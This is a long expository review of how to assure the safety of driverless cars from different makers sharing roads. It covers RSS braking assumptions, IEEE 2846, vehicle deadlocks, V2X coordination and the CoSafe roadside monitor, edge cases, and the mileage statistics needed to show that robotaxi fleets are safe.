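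Two makes of car can each pass a safety test with a reference car and still be unsafe together. In an illustrative case, all cars travel at 20 m/s with 20 meters between them, and the reference car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². Make X reacts in 0.6 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 52 meters to stop. It has 53 meters when following the reference car, so it passes. Make Y reacts as fast as the reference car but brakes at 8 m/s². The reference car needs 43 meters to stop and has 45 when following Y, so Y passes too. But when X follows Y, it has only 45 of the 52 meters it needs to stop.

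The remedy in the model is a stricter test. When the test uses one reference car, a new make must brake no harder than that car and stop in no greater distance, unless it could safely follow even the hardest-braking car. X and Y both fail, and any two makes that pass are safe together even though nobody has tested them together. A regulator could run such a test without seeing any company's software, which addresses the industry's worry about trade secrets. Li and colleagues can specify the test exactly because their cars differ in only two numbers. They leave open how a regulator should choose reference cars for real vehicles, which differ in more complicated ways.

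### What IEEE 2846 settles

In April 2022, the engineers' association IEEE published IEEE 2846 (IEEE, 2022), the nearest thing to an industry agreement on such assumptions. For a set of traffic scenarios, the standard lists the assumptions about other road users that a developer's safety model must take into account. In the formula, for example, a developer must have some value for how hard the car in front may brake, but the standard does not specify whether to use 8 or 10. According to the working group's page, IEEE's *WG*, the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system.

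Li and colleagues add that IEEE 2846 includes no procedure for checking conformity and no required behavior for the driverless car itself, so two conforming cars may still be unsafe together. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) makes the related criticism that the standard covers what other people may reasonably do, but not what they may reasonably expect from the driverless car, which a human driver waiting at an intersection needs to know.

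The standard is still active. An amendment, numbered 2846a-2025, adds scenarios with lane changes and more kinds of road users. Its approved draft came out only in May 2026, with the formal edition due that summer, according to the working group's status report from IEEE (2026). A companion guide, IEEE 3321, has been available since April 2025 and describes ways to arrive at values and validate them. The group invited proposals for new projects at a workshop in July 2026. Its eight voting members include Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Aurora. Neither Tesla, one of the three makes that carry passengers in Austin, nor Mobileye, which proposed RSS, has a vote on the assumptions.

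Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2017 that regulators should set the values, because each value determines what drivers may assume about each other. They were right that regulators should decide, because a committee of competitors can agree on a list of assumptions much more easily than on a number that would slow some of their cars and not others.

### Numbers from human driving

A regulator that wanted to set the values would probably start from recordings of human traffic. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) used such recordings to derive speed and acceleration limits for IEEE 2846 in four scenarios. It left intersections, roundabouts, motorways and hidden road users for later work, and these include much of what makes city driving hard.

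*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) applied the RSS distance to highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways. It used a response time of 0.6 seconds, an acceleration of 5 m/s² and braking values of 6 and 8 m/s². The value of 6 was chosen so that the result would roughly match a rule of thumb taught to German drivers, that the gap in meters should be half the speed in kilometers per hour. At 100 km/h the rule gives 50 meters and RSS gives 48. The study then collected pairs of cars that started at a safe distance and later got too close.

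*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* used the same recordings to compare RSS with other models. These included the models that UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping, uses to define which crashes an automated car should be able to prevent. In some cases the regulation's models neglect a driver's ability to prevent a crash by driving defensively, taking mild action early. This is relevant to RSS too, because in its original form the proper response begins only once the gap is too short. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) proposed a version of RSS for human-driven cars that brakes gently at first and then harder. It needs a longer warning distance but is less likely to surprise the driver behind.

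Values fitted to average human behavior may also be too risky in bad conditions and too cautious in good ones, according to the summary of earlier calibration studies in *VLM-CASE* (2026). Researchers have responded by letting the values change. *SafeCast* (2025) estimates acceleration and braking limits from the recorded movements of nearby road users, with different settings for highways and cities. This should help a single car, but it brings back the earlier problem when there are several makes, because two cars on one street could infer different limits for each other at the same moment, and no inspector could look up which was correct.

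Response time needs the same care. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that do some of their computing outside the vehicle. If the data link added 0.2 seconds to the response time in the original example, the safe gap would grow from 43 to 51 meters.

### When others do not keep the rules

The proof holds only while everyone stays within the assumed limits, and most drivers in mixed traffic have never heard of them. Koopman and colleagues list many ways the assumptions can fail on real roads. The owner of the car in front may have fitted better brakes or tires. The rear car's brakes may be wet or overheated. One car may brake on cleared pavement while the other, half a meter to the side, is on ice.

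A driverless car that always prepared for the worst braking and road conditions would be useless. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives a gap of about 40 meters at 25 m/s (56 mph) when both cars have good brakes and good pavement, but 727 meters if the rear car is on ice and the front car can brake at more than 1 g. The paper therefore defends assuming reasonable conditions instead. A driverless car that allowed for the car ahead having a race car's brakes would always have to leave a longer gap, which human drivers do not do.

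Even an ordinary RSS gap may be hard to keep. At 45 mph the gap is 43 meters, which is plenty of room for a driver in the next lane to move into. If a car takes the middle of the gap, the robotaxi has only 19 meters left and must drop back another 24. Driving 2 m/s slower than the traffic, it needs 12 seconds to do this, and if somebody moves in every 12 seconds it never gets its gap back. Some drivers may even learn to exploit its caution. The intruder is at fault under the rules, but the robotaxi's passengers still have too little room in front of them.

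Defenders can answer that *b* is only a promised minimum. A robotaxi that actually brakes at 8 m/s² needs 14 meters to stop in this example, so the 19 meters it has left are enough on a dry road. This is a good answer, although it suggests that the developer should have used a higher value for dry roads. Koopman and colleagues propose a similar approach, which is to divide the ODD into many small sets of conditions, such as dry and flat or icy and steep, and prove safety separately for each. That leaves uncertainty about whether the car has correctly judged which set it is in.

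A Level 4 operator can restrict its operational design domain (ODD) so that it needs only a few sets of values. A Level 5 car would need values for every surface, slope and kind of weather in which a competent human would drive, and it would have to recognize each condition in time. The same formula applies at Level 5, but the evidence for the values used at Level 4 would not cover all these conditions.

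Mobileye has also proposed applying the rules to human drivers. In 2018, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggested building RSS into ordinary cars, which would brake gently whenever the driver came too close to the car ahead. They estimated that this would eliminate about 99% of front-to-rear crashes, compared with a 64% reduction in front-to-rear injury crashes from the emergency braking then on sale. Their estimate assumes that the equipment fails in fewer than one in a hundred dangerous situations. Drivers would be able to switch the system off, and older cars without it would remain on the road for many years.

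### Avoiding blame, avoiding a crash and making progress

A car can follow the RSS rules and still hit someone. Suppose a pedestrian waits at a crosswalk with a red light while a car approaches on green. RSS allows the car to keep its speed on the assumption that the pedestrian will stay on the sidewalk. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible. Many courts might agree, but a city that wants fewer deaths also cares whether the car could have approached more slowly. The fifth rule narrows the gap between avoiding blame and avoiding a crash by requiring the car to brake or swerve if that would help, but by then the car may already be going too fast to avoid hitting the pedestrian.

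Under RSS, nobody is clearly to blame for some crashes. For example, a robotaxi may be following a car on the highway when that car swerves at the last moment, revealing a stopped vehicle ahead. At 30 m/s the robotaxi would need about 45 meters to stop, even with hard braking and no delay. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that highway drivers commonly keep much less distance than that, so RSS allows the robotaxi to assume that the car in front is keeping a safe distance. If that assumption is wrong and the robotaxi hits the stopped vehicle, the robotaxi is not responsible, and the driver who swerved was not in the collision. The rules can also assign blame to the wrong party. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) notes that a vehicle may help other road users by departing from the proper response, but the departure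 would still count against it under RSS.

The larger gap in RSS is that its guarantee covers only collisions. If two cars meet nose to nose in a parking garage, both must stop and either may then reverse, but neither has to.

Part of the reason is that RSS compares a car with each of its neighbors separately and applies the strictest resulting limit. This makes the rules quick to compute and possible to prove, and it works for collisions because a collision always involves some pair of vehicles. But a deadlock may not be apparent from any single pair. If four cars reach an intersection together and each must yield to the car on its right, every car correctly waits and none can move. *CoSafe* (2026), a system that monitors several driverless vehicles at once, looks for such closed chains of waiting, which it can detect only with a view of the whole scene.

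Differences in how vehicles yield can do as much damage as differences in their brakes. Li and colleagues simulated warehouse robots that planned routes in the same way but followed 256 different rules for when to stop for another robot. Only 38 of the rules worked when every robot used the same one. The largest group of rules that worked in any mixture contained five, even though the robots already waited for random times to break standoffs. Robots that yielded to the left could not avoid colliding with robots that yielded to the right. A grid of warehouse cells is much simpler than a street, so the proportions mean little for traffic. But a developer that tested its car only against copies of itself would have approved all 38 rules, including ones that fail when mixed.

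Defenders reply that RSS is a safety check that can be added to any driving software, and was never meant to decide who goes first. Mobileye also made usefulness one of RSS's design goals, to rule out cars that block traffic. The defenders' description is fair, but it leaves each company to write the software that gets its cars moving again, and a standoff can involve cars running different companies' software. Companies could agree on further rules for such cases, such as which car reverses in a narrow street, or their cars could settle it by radio as they meet.

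## The view that vehicles of different makes must coordinate

People who want vehicles to coordinate argue that some hazards arise from how vehicles interact rather than from any one vehicle. Several cars can each make a reasonable choice, and those choices can still be incompatible. Better software in each car may not remove such a hazard, because no car is making a mistake that its developer could fix.

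### Two cautious cars at an intersection

Suppose two driverless cars of different makes are driving straight through an intersection without signals or signs, one from the south and one from the west. Each is 25 meters from the point where their paths cross and is traveling at 10 m/s (22 mph), so both would get there in 2.5 seconds. Each ADS predicts the collision and brakes at 4 m/s². Both cars stop 12.5 meters short of the crossing point.

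Each ADS will now enter the intersection only if it predicts that no other car will cross its path in the next few seconds. Each detects a car that is facing the intersection and could start at any moment, so each waits. Nothing changes in front of either car, so both will keep waiting until someone intervenes.

*STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such states with a diagram in which an arrow runs from each stopped car to the car it is waiting for. Any closed loop of arrows is a deadlock. The loop here has two arrows, and either car could break it by going, but if both go at once, they are on a collision course again. A rule such as yielding to the right would settle this case, although it fails when four cars arrive together.

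*CoSafe*, a study that researchers at Fudan University released in November 2026, provides the best evidence that caution can produce deadlocks. The researchers tested ARGUS, an existing safety system that monitors a single car and takes over when it predicts danger. In simulations with three driving systems, ARGUS cut collisions from 296 to 61, but deadlocks rose from 14 to 40. Some of those deadlocks probably replaced collisions, which is an improvement, but a developer that counted only collisions would have missed the increase in deadlocks.

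### Four classes of cooperation

V2X is radio communication between vehicles, and between vehicles and roadside equipment. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), usually called J3216, divides cooperation through V2X into four classes.

| Class | What the message conveys | Example | Effect on the two waiting cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, status-sharing | Where I am and what I see | A roadside device reports a pedestrian approaching a crosswalk | Each learns that the other has stopped, which it already knew |
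| B, intent-sharing | What I plan to do | A car announces a left turn and the car behind adjusts its speed | Helps if just one announces that it will go |
| C, agreement-seeking | What we could do together | Two cars agree on who merges first | One proposes that the other go first, and the other accepts |
| D, prescriptive | What you are to do | A roadside unit directs cars that are merging | The unit sends one across and holds the other |

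The crosswalk example comes from FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary. The left-turn example comes from *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023). SAE's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) covers the merge directed from the roadside and includes a procedure for testing it in simulation and on a track.

The classes of cooperation differ in how far they commit the sender and receiver. *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2023) explains that a car that shares its intent carries out its plan whatever the receiver does, and that the receiver may ignore the message. Cars reach an agreement by exchanging messages, but according to FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025), a car may still depart from the agreed plan, so every other car must drive competently if it does. Prescriptive cooperation requires a prior understanding that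 the receiver will obey, so FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025) excludes pedestrians and human-driven cars from this class. A radio in a human-driven car can report the car's position but can't make the driver follow an instruction.

ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS)* (2024), a study by a European standards body, describes how cars might agree on a maneuver. A car that needs room broadcasts a request, or another car offers to make room. The others can accept, refuse or propose an alternative path. The maneuver starts only when every car that must take part has accepted, and reaching agreement can take several rounds when three or more cars are involved.

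The study was preparation for a standard, and its annex describes five message formats: three from French, German and European research projects, one from a joint proposal and one from SAE. Two cars whose makers had adopted different formats could both have the radio and still be unable to negotiate. A common format would not be enough either. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) points out that coordinated action still depends on what each car's planning software does with the message.

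### How CoSafe works

CoSafe avoids negotiation by letting a roadside unit decide. It works in steps of a quarter of a second. In each step, every participating driverless car sends the unit three things:

- an encoded overhead view of what its sensors detect
- its position, heading and speed
- its intentions, meaning the path its ADS plans to drive and the goal behind that path, such as a left turn.

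The unit merges these views with data from its own sensors, a detailed map and the state of the traffic lights. It then estimates where each road user will be over the next three seconds. It uses the paths that participating cars send, but must predict the paths of human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians.

The unit makes four checks on each driverless car. For collisions, it draws a slightly enlarged box around every road user and looks for overlaps at any moment in the three seconds. It also checks whether the car will pass a red light or stop sign without stopping. For deadlocks, it finds road users that have stood still without a valid reason, draws an arrow from each one to any road user whose path conflicts with its own, and looks for closed loops. A stopped car's predicted path is only the spot where it stands, so the unit uses the path from just before the stop. The last check finds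 stalled cars, which are standing still without a valid reason and are not waiting for anybody.

The unit overrides any driverless car that fails a check and keeps directing it for a short time afterward, so that control does not switch rapidly back and forth. Driverless cars that pass all four checks keep driving themselves.

For each car it overrides, the unit adapts a library of typical movements to the scene and adds the option of simply braking. It discards any path that would leave the road or hit someone it is not directing. It penalizes each remaining path more the further it departs from what the ADS had planned and the closer it passes to others. It then picks the combination with the lowest total penalty in which no two cars conflict.

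In the intersection example, both cars fail the deadlock check. The unit gives priority to the car that would reach the shared space first and keeps to that decision in later steps, so priority does not switch back and forth. The car with priority crosses while the other holds back.

CoSafe cannot command a human-driven car, which has no automated driving system to carry out the instruction. It treats that car as a moving obstacle and plans around it. If a driverless car and a human driver are waiting for each other, CoSafe can tell only the driverless car to move.

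### The results in simulation

The researchers tested CoSafe on InterDrive, a set of 46 routes in the CARLA driving simulator. Each route puts two to eight driverless cars on overlapping paths through intersections, merges and lane changes, among other simulated vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Seven research driving systems each drove the routes with and without CoSafe. In the main tests, all the driverless cars on a route used the same system.

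The driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for violations, with 100 for a perfect run. CoSafe raised the score by 70.03% on average, but the gains varied widely. The weakest system, VAD, rose from 31 to 82, while the strongest, CoLMDriver, whose cars already negotiate with one another, rose from 80 to 91. Safety violations fell by 87.80%, from 492 to 60, and two systems, VAD and UniAD, had accounted for 303 of the original violations. A commercial fleet that rarely crashes would gain much less from CoSafe.

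With CoSafe, collisions fell from 371 to 30 and deadlocks from 56 to 18, although VAD's deadlocks rose from one to five. CoSafe cannot make a car reverse, so it stops all the cars when they are already too close to get past each other. The seven systems still completed only 47% to 83% of the routes without a violation when using CoSafe.

CoSafe's average F3 score for identifying unsafe cars was 0.930, where 1 is perfect. F3 combines false alarms and missed dangers, with more weight on missed dangers. The unit intervened before about 94% of the violations that occurred without it, and about 16% of its interventions were unnecessary.

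The researchers also removed or replaced parts of CoSafe, using a driving system called TCP.

| Version | Driving score | Collisions | Deadlocks | Stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP alone | 71 | 21 | 4 | 4 |
| Full CoSafe | 92 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| No sensor data from the cars | 78 | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| No deadlock or stalling checks | 84 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Best path for each car, chosen separately | 57 | 82 | 1 | 0 |
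| Priority by order of arrival | 83 | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Random pauses | 72 | 26 | 8 | 6 |

Without the deadlock and stalling checks, CoSafe still prevented nearly all the collisions, but deadlocks more than doubled compared with TCP alone. ARGUS showed the same pattern, which strongly supports treating deadlock as a separate hazard.

Random pauses led to more collisions and more deadlocks here than no intervention. This counts against random waiting as a way out of standoffs, which those who would assure each system on its own can propose. The pauses lasted two seconds at most, though, and a better design might succeed. Priority by order of arrival, which is close to an ordinary traffic rule, removed half the deadlocks but only three of the 21 collisions.

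### Mixing different systems

The most relevant test for streets like those in Austin put three different systems, TCP, LMDrive and UniAD, on the same routes. CoSafe raised the driving score from 55 to 83. Collisions fell from 51 to 9, deadlocks from 6 to 2 and stalls from 18 to 6. The roadside unit had no information about which system was driving which car.

However, the researchers gave every car the same software for encoding its overhead view. Rival companies would first have to agree on that format. Their cars may also produce different kinds of output. One car's software may draw boxes around objects while another's marks which patches of road are occupied, and *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language* (2025) notes that such outputs cannot be combined without extra processing. Even two copies of one design can misread each other's data if their developers trained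 them on slightly different examples. In the survey reported in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), almost all the respondents who used V2X named incompatible models as a major barrier to deployment.

Cars could avoid this problem by exchanging messages in ordinary language, as CoLMDriver's cars do through a language model. In the CoSafe tests, though, CoLMDriver took an average of 4.8 seconds to compute each step, during which a car at 30 mph travels 64 meters. Faster models may well remove this delay, but CoLMDriver's cars also deadlocked seven times without CoSafe, despite negotiating.

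Cheng and colleagues give another reason for doubt. Their program searches for deadlocks in simulation by changing routes and start times until several cars reach the same piece of road at the same time. They tested it on Roach, a system trained to drive from examples and experience, and on OpenCDA, whose cars communicate and cooperate. Across an intersection, a T-junction, a roundabout and a highway merge, it found an average of 46 deadlocks with Roach and 48 with OpenCDA, counting only those that people confirmed from the recordings. With randomly generated traffic, the figures were 5 and 22.

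In one of the OpenCDA deadlocks, a car slowed down to join a group of vehicles on the highway while the group's leader slowed down to avoid it. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenCDA's fixed rules for cooperation are too sensitive to the order in which the cars make their decisions. The program searched for failures, so these counts are weak evidence of how often deadlocks would happen in traffic. All the cars in a run also used the same software. But if cars of a single make can exchange messages and still deadlock, a radio link between cars of two makes does not guarantee that they will avoid it.

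### The equipment on the road

China has gone furthest among the countries with recent figures. It had more than 11,000 roadside units by early 2026, according to 范 (2026), in *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X*. In the first half of the year, 4.03% of the new passenger cars delivered there came with C-V2X, the cellular version of V2X. If the same share of all cars on the road had it, both cars would be equipped in about one of every 600 random encounters. Carmakers have been reluctant to pay for equipment that does little for sales. An unnamed industry source told 范 that work on a mandatory standard had begun.

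In August 2026, India's government proposed requiring vehicle-to-vehicle radio in the major vehicle categories from October 2028, according to Telangana Today's *Centre proposes phased rollout of V2V communication systems in vehicles from 2027* (2026).

In the United States, the FCC's *Second Report and Order* set technical rules for C-V2X, which is replacing an older radio system in the same band. Federal grants are paying for regional projects. One of the larger ones will connect 750 roadside units, some of them virtual, with about 400 transit, emergency and freight vehicles in Maricopa County, Arizona, according to RCR Wireless' *DoT releases national V2X plan*. Phoenix is in that county, and Waymo alone has at least 500 robotaxis there.

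Low numbers of equipped cars matter less for driverless cars than for private ones, because an operator can equip a whole fleet at once. Two robotaxi companies could have their cars exchanging messages in Austin long before most human drivers had a radio. The equipment's limited functions are a larger problem. China's crash-rating program tests V2X on warnings, such as one about a hidden car about to cross. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* describes an American field test that gave drivers signal information and red-light warnings in poor visibility. These functions are useful, but they only share status, which doesn't help two cars that can already see each other waiting.

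Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2023) expect most traffic to mix different levels of automation for decades, and think negotiation will not always be feasible in such traffic. They recommend sharing status and intent instead, which requires less of the other party.

### Lost messages, false messages and wrong instructions

Because radio links can fail, the CoSafe tests included delayed and lost instructions from the roadside unit. The driving system TCP scored 71 alone and 92 with CoSafe. It scored 90 when instructions were delayed by a quarter of a second, 83 when they were delayed by half a second, and 90 when 30% of them were lost. A car that receives no instruction follows its own plan, so if the unit stops sending instructions, the cars are about as safe as they were without it. Computing time was not a problem either, since the unit needed about 80 milliseconds per intervention, less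 than half the time the fastest driving system took to plan.

The tests disturbed only the messages going to the cars. The unit also depends on messages from the cars, and it accepts what each car reports about its plans. If a faulty or hacked car reported that it would stop and then drove on, the unit could send another car into its path. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists jamming and forged messages among the threats to V2X and recommends that each car keep hard safety limits of its own to limit the damage if coordination fails. Messages can also be wrong without tampering. ETSI warns that a small error in a car's estimate of its own position can place it in the wrong lane on everyone else's map.

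A roadside unit is also a new shared point of failure. Developers who work separately tend to make different mistakes, but a fault in the unit's software could affect every car in range, whatever its make. CoSafe's own tests show how much harm this could do. When the unit chose each car's path separately, TCP had 82 collisions, nearly four times as many as with no roadside unit.

### Responsibility for an overridden car

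If a car crashes while following the unit's path, its manufacturer can blame the owner of the unit, who can blame the data that the cars sent. ETSI would allow prescriptive messages only with special permission from an authority, and would have the receiving car check each message before acting on it. ETSI does not specify what responsibility manufacturers keep over the life of a driverless vehicle after they sell it.

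In CoSafe, the car follows the path it receives. Its manufacturer's safety case would therefore have to cover roadside software that somebody else wrote and can change. If the car could refuse the path, the manufacturer would keep more control, but the roadside unit could no longer rely on the gap it had just opened for another vehicle. A reasonable compromise would let a car refuse only when its own sensors detected an imminent collision, and its developer would have to show how rarely it refuses.

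### Whether onboard prediction is enough

Many developers would rather improve their cars' predictions than depend on radio communication. SAE says automated driving does not need cooperation to be safe. If "safe" means free of collisions, the intersection example supports this, since both cars stopped in time without communicating.

ETSI argues that sensors cannot detect another driver's route or preferences. Cars make up for the uncertainty by driving slower and waiting for larger gaps, which holds up traffic. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues likewise argue in *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (2025) that cars need to know each other's intentions accurately to coordinate, and note that each car can send its own directly.

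Prediction alone also logically cannot determine which car should go first when two are waiting for each other. If each predicts that the other will wait, each should go, and then both predictions are wrong. Either car could safely go first, but choosing between them requires a traffic rule, chance, a message, or something similar. The case for coordination is therefore much stronger for keeping traffic moving than for preventing crashes.

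A Level 4 operator could confine its service to streets with roadside units, such as those in the 60 square kilometers that Beijing has equipped in its Yizhuang district. A Level 5 car would have to cross rural intersections that have none, and would meet cars too old to have a compatible radio. Its developer could use coordination where available, but would still need a way to resolve deadlocks without it.

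## The view that driving without limits cannot be assured in advance

The three views so far all require a description, in advance, of the conditions in which a car will drive. A developer needs it to write a safety case, and a regulator to choose braking values. Skeptics argue that nobody can write such a description for a Level 5 car. The car might turn out to be very safe, but in their view nobody could have good grounds for saying so before it had driven among the public for years.

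### The open context

Engineers usually study the surroundings a safety-critical system will work in, derive a finite list of requirements, each with a pass mark, and test the system against the list. Simon Burton, then a safety director at Bosch, explains in the University of York's *Bounding the open context* (2020) that this method does not fit automated driving because driving is an "open context", meaning that traffic is too complex and changes too much for anyone to fully specify the surroundings at design time. The list may therefore always be incomplete, and a car that meets every requirement on it can still be unsafe. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, add that using AI in an open context makes the assurance process itself more uncertain.

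Level 4 cars also drive in an open context, since a mapped district of Phoenix still has loose dogs and ladders that fall off trucks. But the ODD makes the problem smaller. If it excludes snow, a developer working on the left turn described earlier need not work out how far an oncoming car might slide. The developer can also count the intersections inside the map, sort them by layout and speed limit, and report what share of the combinations it has tested. Nobody knows how many situations "anywhere a competent human could drive" includes, so a Level 5 developer that had tested a million could not tell whether that was most of them or very few.

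An ODD also lets an operator withdraw its cars from one type of road, as Waymo did when it stopped its freeway rides earlier in 2026. A Level 5 operator would lose that option. Waymo soon had to withdraw from freeways again. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near San Francisco. In a separate incident, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo's corrections after the earlier incidents were evidently not enough, but it only had to stop driverless rides on freeways and kept carrying passengers on surface streets.

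In 2024, a group of specialists from the car industry, aviation and machine learning met in Germany to discuss how to assure autonomous systems. Their report, *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez et al., 2024), describes verifying a learning system's decisions in unforeseen situations as an unsolved problem. It also criticizes the industry for specifying ODDs inconsistently. A vaguely defined ODD adds little to a Level 4 safety case.

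### Rare situations that add up

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the same argument from the perspective of machine learning in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. He defines an edge case as anything missing or too rare in the training data, even if it looks ordinary to a person. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on a stop sign's fixed pole, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they want to, and go. If a construction worker is holding the same sign on a loose pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around. Any training set will have plenty of people, poles and stop signs, but the right response depends on how they are combined.

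Each rare situation hardly matters by itself, but Koopman worries that there may be so many that together they are common. The invented numbers below show why this matters for testing. In both columns, a car meets some rare situation every 10,000 miles.

| | Fewer kinds | More kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of rare situation | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Each kind arises once per | 100 million miles | 1 billion miles |
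| Share of kinds the fleet has met after 275 million miles | 94% | 24% |
| After that, a kind it has never met arises once per | 156,000 miles | 13,000 miles |

The chance that a fleet has not yet met a given kind of edge case after *n* miles is e^(−n/m), where *m* is the average distance between occurrences. After the same distance, a fleet facing fewer kinds has met most of them, while one facing more still meets new kinds almost as often as on its first day. Early on, a developer would struggle to tell which case applied, because the overall frequency of edge cases is the same in both. Most of these encounters would presumably be harmless, and Koopman accepts that a developer need not catch every edge case, only enough that people will tolerate the remaining risk. Koopman thinks this is "easily a decade away", if anyone can do it at all.

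Training on a known edge case does not always fix it. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said the new software was fully in place. The fleet also drove many more miles after that date than before it, so the fix may have helped, but it did not end the problem.

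Robotaxi companies already handle many edge cases by having the car send a query to a remote human assistant. Koopman regards this as an admission that training alone will not be enough, and doubts that robotaxis are viable for general use without such assistants. The car must first detect that it needs help, but machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The assistant must then answer correctly. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) describes a robotaxi in Austin that sent a query in January 2026 about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the bus, as three human drivers had already done. Waymo replies that an independent audit found its remote assistance program in line with industry best practice.

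A Level 5 fleet could use the same help, but it would need a reliable radio link on every road and enough staff for a storm that left cars across a region needing help at the same time.

Skeptics have been too pessimistic before. The roboticist Rodney Brooks once expected edge cases to keep both Level 4 and Level 5 cars off the streets for a very long time, especially without a human inside, but thousands of Level 4 cars now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. A general AI model may well understand a stop sign in a worker's hand, though doing so quickly and nearly every time is harder. Koopman's figure of a decade is therefore a guess about progress. Burton's point about incomplete lists does not depend on such a guess, because better driving would not by itself show how complete the list was.

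### The mileage arithmetic

A developer that cannot list the hazards could instead let the car drive and count the deaths. As with the left turns earlier, after *n* miles without a death, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n* per mile. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with the same confidence that a fleet does no worse, the developer would need 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death.

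Kalra and Paddock published this calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND. They estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Google's fleet, which later became Waymo, then had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles in six years. Proving an improvement takes longer. A fleet with a true death rate 20% below the human one would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating any improvement with 95% confidence. If the true difference were 5%, it would have to drive 215 billion miles.

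Many people concluded from these numbers that test driving could never settle the matter, but the fleets have since grown much larger. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At 50 million miles a quarter, it passed 275 million in the first days of July. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, had earlier estimated that Waymo would need about 20 years without a death at the deployment rates of that time. That rate is roughly 14 million miles a year, a distance Waymo now drives in less than a month.

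The condition of no deaths is harder to meet. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The Waymo may have done nothing wrong, but the human rate of 1.09 includes every death, whoever was to blame. A comparable count of the fleet's deaths therefore has to include this one, and each death raises the number of miles needed.

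| Deaths counted | 95% upper limit on the death rate | Miles needed to match 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 711 million |

Waymo could reach any of these totals within a few years. If its true death rate were 80% below the human one, it would have a better than 80% chance of passing the test by having two deaths or fewer in 578 million miles. Comparing a single fleet's death rate with the national rate is also somewhat unfair to the fleet. When two human drivers collide and one dies, the national rate spreads that death over the miles of both cars, whereas a fleet's rate counts the whole death against the fleet's miles alone. Waymo avoids this by comparing vehicles involved in crashes. It says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths in the places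 where it operates, and it does not report deaths separately.

Even a successful result would apply only to the kinds of roads and conditions in which the cars had been tested. Kalra and Paddock used the national death rate because their figures were for cars that drive in all the conditions a human can. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas with no appreciable snow. If 2% of a country's driving is on snow or ice, a fleet that drove a representative mix of roads would need nearly 14 billion miles to collect 275 million in those conditions. The developer could reduce that mileage by sending more cars north in winter, but it could target only snow and other conditions it had already thought of.

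### New software and new neighbors

The total also combines miles from many versions of the car. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to Waymo's software and vehicles make it difficult to draw firm conclusions from the old miles. Waymo answers that safety researchers routinely combine versions of a technology, that recent miles make up most of its total, and that it evaluates each new release before use. Combining versions is reasonable if releases mostly improve on earlier ones. If each major release had to be driven 275 million miles, Waymo would need to leave its software unchanged for over 16 months at its present pace. With the 20,000 cars it plans to have by the end of 2027, and the same mileage per car, this would take about 100 days.

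Assurance is harder when several makes of driverless car share the road. *k* makes form k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Six developers were operating, testing or mapping in Austin in 2026, which would make 15 pairs if all of them carried passengers. A major release by one developer could change how its car behaves toward the other five makes. If each developer issued four such releases a year, there would be 24 releases and up to 120 changes across the pairs.

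Each pair also meets rarely. The developer in the earlier example needed three million left turns without a collision to show a rate below one collision per million turns. If one oncoming car in a thousand belonged to a particular rival, the developer would need three billion turns to get three million facing that rival's cars.

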